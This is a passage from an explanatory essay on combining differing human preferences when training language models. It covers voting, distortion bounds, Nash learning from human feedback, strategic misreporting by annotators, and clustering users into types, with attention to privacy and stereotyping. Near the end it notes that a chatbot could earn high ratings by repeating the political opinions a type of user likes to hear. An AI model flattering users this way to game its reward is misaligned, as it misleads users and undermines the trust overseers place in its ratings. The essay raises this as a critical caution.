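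Voting does not require a common unit or a common zero, and if everyone votes it does not require types either. But it does not take into account how much people care, and a minority of 10 per cent can lose every vote. Developers of language models also can't ask everybody about every pair of answers, so they would have to use a fitted model to predict most of the votes.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses real data to show how a model with only one type can miss a small group. The data are nine choices between train routes from each of 388 travellers in Switzerland. The model assumes that people agree on how fast, cheap or comfortable each route is, but differ in how much each quality matters to them. With one type, the model gave nearly all the weight to comfort and matched 80.7 per cent of an average traveller's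 choices. A railway that relied on this result would have concluded that price hardly mattered to anyone. With three types, the model matched 84.5 per cent and identified a group of 38 travellers who cared mostly about cost.

The number three was the researchers' choice, though, rather than a finding about Swiss travellers. They allowed up to 12 types, and the algorithm always used as many as they allowed. Three seemed the best compromise between matching people's choices and keeping the types distinct. "Comfort" is also a loose label. The researchers defined it only where one route had both fewer changes and more frequent trains, and left the model to fill in the other 28 per cent of comparisons. They suggest that this freedom may explain why comfort received all the weight in the one-type model.

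### How far voting can fall short of the average

Developers who want the highest average reward but have only comparisons can ask how badly a method might do. Gölz and colleagues measure this by the method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model with rationality parameter $\beta$.

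With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5. To see why, suppose 1 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 99 per cent value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.004. The minority chooses the special answer almost every time, while the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, and every comparison splits evenly. The special answer is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other, but the data give no clue which one it is.

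Pooled training can do worse than this. When nothing limits how far the language model can move from the original, pooled training picks the Borda winner, and the researchers prove only that its distortion is at most the square of the bound, or about 6.4 at $\beta = 5$. When training has to keep the model close to the original, as it does in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

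An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback always achieves the lower bound. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a head-to-head vote, mixing several answers at random if necessary. Its worst-case guarantee is strong, but it does worse than the Borda count for some populations. For example, if the walkers make no mistakes, it chooses resurfacing, with an average gain of 3.2, while the Borda count chooses the stepping stones, with 5.0.

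Mistakes can help here, because people make fewer of them when they care more. With $\beta = 1$ and the gains in the table, the stepping stones win 52 per cent of the vote against resurfacing and 75 per cent against the ramp, so Nash learning chooses them too. Distortion still measures only the average, so a method with low distortion may serve a small group very badly.

### Reasons to misreport

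People who know how a rule combines their preferences may have a reason to misstate them. Under the worst-off rule, type B walkers could claim that resurfacing and the ramp would each leave them 1 worse off. The stepping stones would then have the highest minimum, and type B would gain 8 instead of 3. Under the weighted average, walkers with prams could get their ramp by claiming that it is worth 50 to them. In comparison data, people can exaggerate without stating a number by choosing more consistently than they naturally would, because the Bradley–Terry model fits a large reward gap to consistent choices.

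Park and colleagues show how much influence one person can have under a version of the minimum rule. Each annotator states her preference between two answers as probabilities. The rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, then rescales the two results to sum to 1. Suppose one annotator's honest view is 60–40 in favour of the first answer and everyone else's is 20–80. The minimums are 0.2 and 0.4, so the group's view is 33–67. If the first annotator reports 87–13 instead, the minimums become 0.2 and 0.13, and the group's view moves to about 60–40, matching her honest view no matter how many people disagree with her.

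The proposed remedy is to charge each annotator for the effect she has on the others. Let $d$ be the distance between an annotator's view and the group's. The method chooses the group view that minimises the sum of $d$ over all annotators. It then charges each annotator the amount by which the others' total distance could have been smaller without her. Reporting honestly is then her best strategy, whatever the others report.

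The proof assumes that annotators care only about the payment and how far the group's view is from their own. Charging people for their opinions may also be hard to arrange. Park and colleagues suggest taxes or adjustments to annotators' pay, but someone with a strong interest in how a widely used model behaves might willingly pay the charge. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies annotators who want to influence the final model's behaviour rather than only the estimated reward, which is closer to what such a person would care about.

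Types give annotators another way to manipulate the system. If a few of them can coordinate so that EM creates a type for them, the worst-off rule may give them as much influence as a large group.

### Should people be sorted at all?

Many of these conflicts disappear if each type can have its own policy. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the model of the train travellers to decisions that unfold over time, and learn a policy for each cluster. In a simulated city, 28 agents had 14 different sets of priorities among reaching their destination, safety and comfort. The method used only four to six clusters, which matched about 91 per cent of an average agent's preferences. In some runs, two clusters with different priorities led to the same behaviour, so separating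 them had no benefit. The method has not yet been tested with real people in this setting.

The strongest argument for sorting people into types is that without it, a system often treats everyone like the majority. In Chakraborty and colleagues' test with a ten-to-one majority, the pooled reward model was wrong about the minority more often than it was right. Sorting also requires less data from each person, since three crossings can be enough to give a walker useful directions. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the total loss which shows that using more clusters fits each person better but makes each cluster's reward harder to estimate.

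But three crossings are enough only because the app fills in the rest from people who resemble her. This is a kind of stereotyping, even if the app doesn't use her age or sex. An app that labels every walker who detours on two of three crossings as type A will misjudge all the type B walkers among them in the same way. Better average accuracy does little to help someone who keeps getting the wrong directions and can't find out why. The harm is smaller if the app stores a probability instead of a label, keeps updating it, and lets her see and correct it.

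Sorting people into types can also reveal things they have not chosen to share. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues formed the three types of train traveller without using travellers' incomes or reasons for travelling, but the types differed in both.

| Main concern | Travellers | Household income, compared with average | Travelling on business | Travelling to shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | −2% | 6% | 9% |
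| Time | 88 | +10% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | −9% | 3% | 16% |

These differences make the types more credible, since one would expect business travellers to care about time. They are too small to reveal any one person's income, and the cost group contains only about six shoppers. But a company with millions of customers and many more choices from each could learn much more, and might charge higher fares to people who seem not to mind paying them. A method that needs little data from each person can still threaten privacy, because a few choices may be enough to infer something a person would rather keep private, such as a disability in a walker who always avoids steps.

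A system built around existing tastes may also reinforce them. If an app always sends type B walkers through the puddle, they may never discover that the detour has become pleasant, and the app will never record the choices that would show they had changed. The stakes are higher with a chatbot. A model that learns which political opinions a type likes to hear can earn high ratings by repeating them, and its users will meet fewer good arguments against their views. The fitted reward can't distinguish an answer that people like because it is right from one they like because it agrees with them.

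This objection is weaker for some uses than for others. Few people would mind an app that remembers whether they like puddles. A type is a reasonable basis for choosing the length or tone of an answer, but a much worse one for choosing which facts to include. When people of different types need different facts, as with the students who did and did not need to hear about the Pell Grant, it is usually better to give everyone the information and let them decide whether it matters to them.
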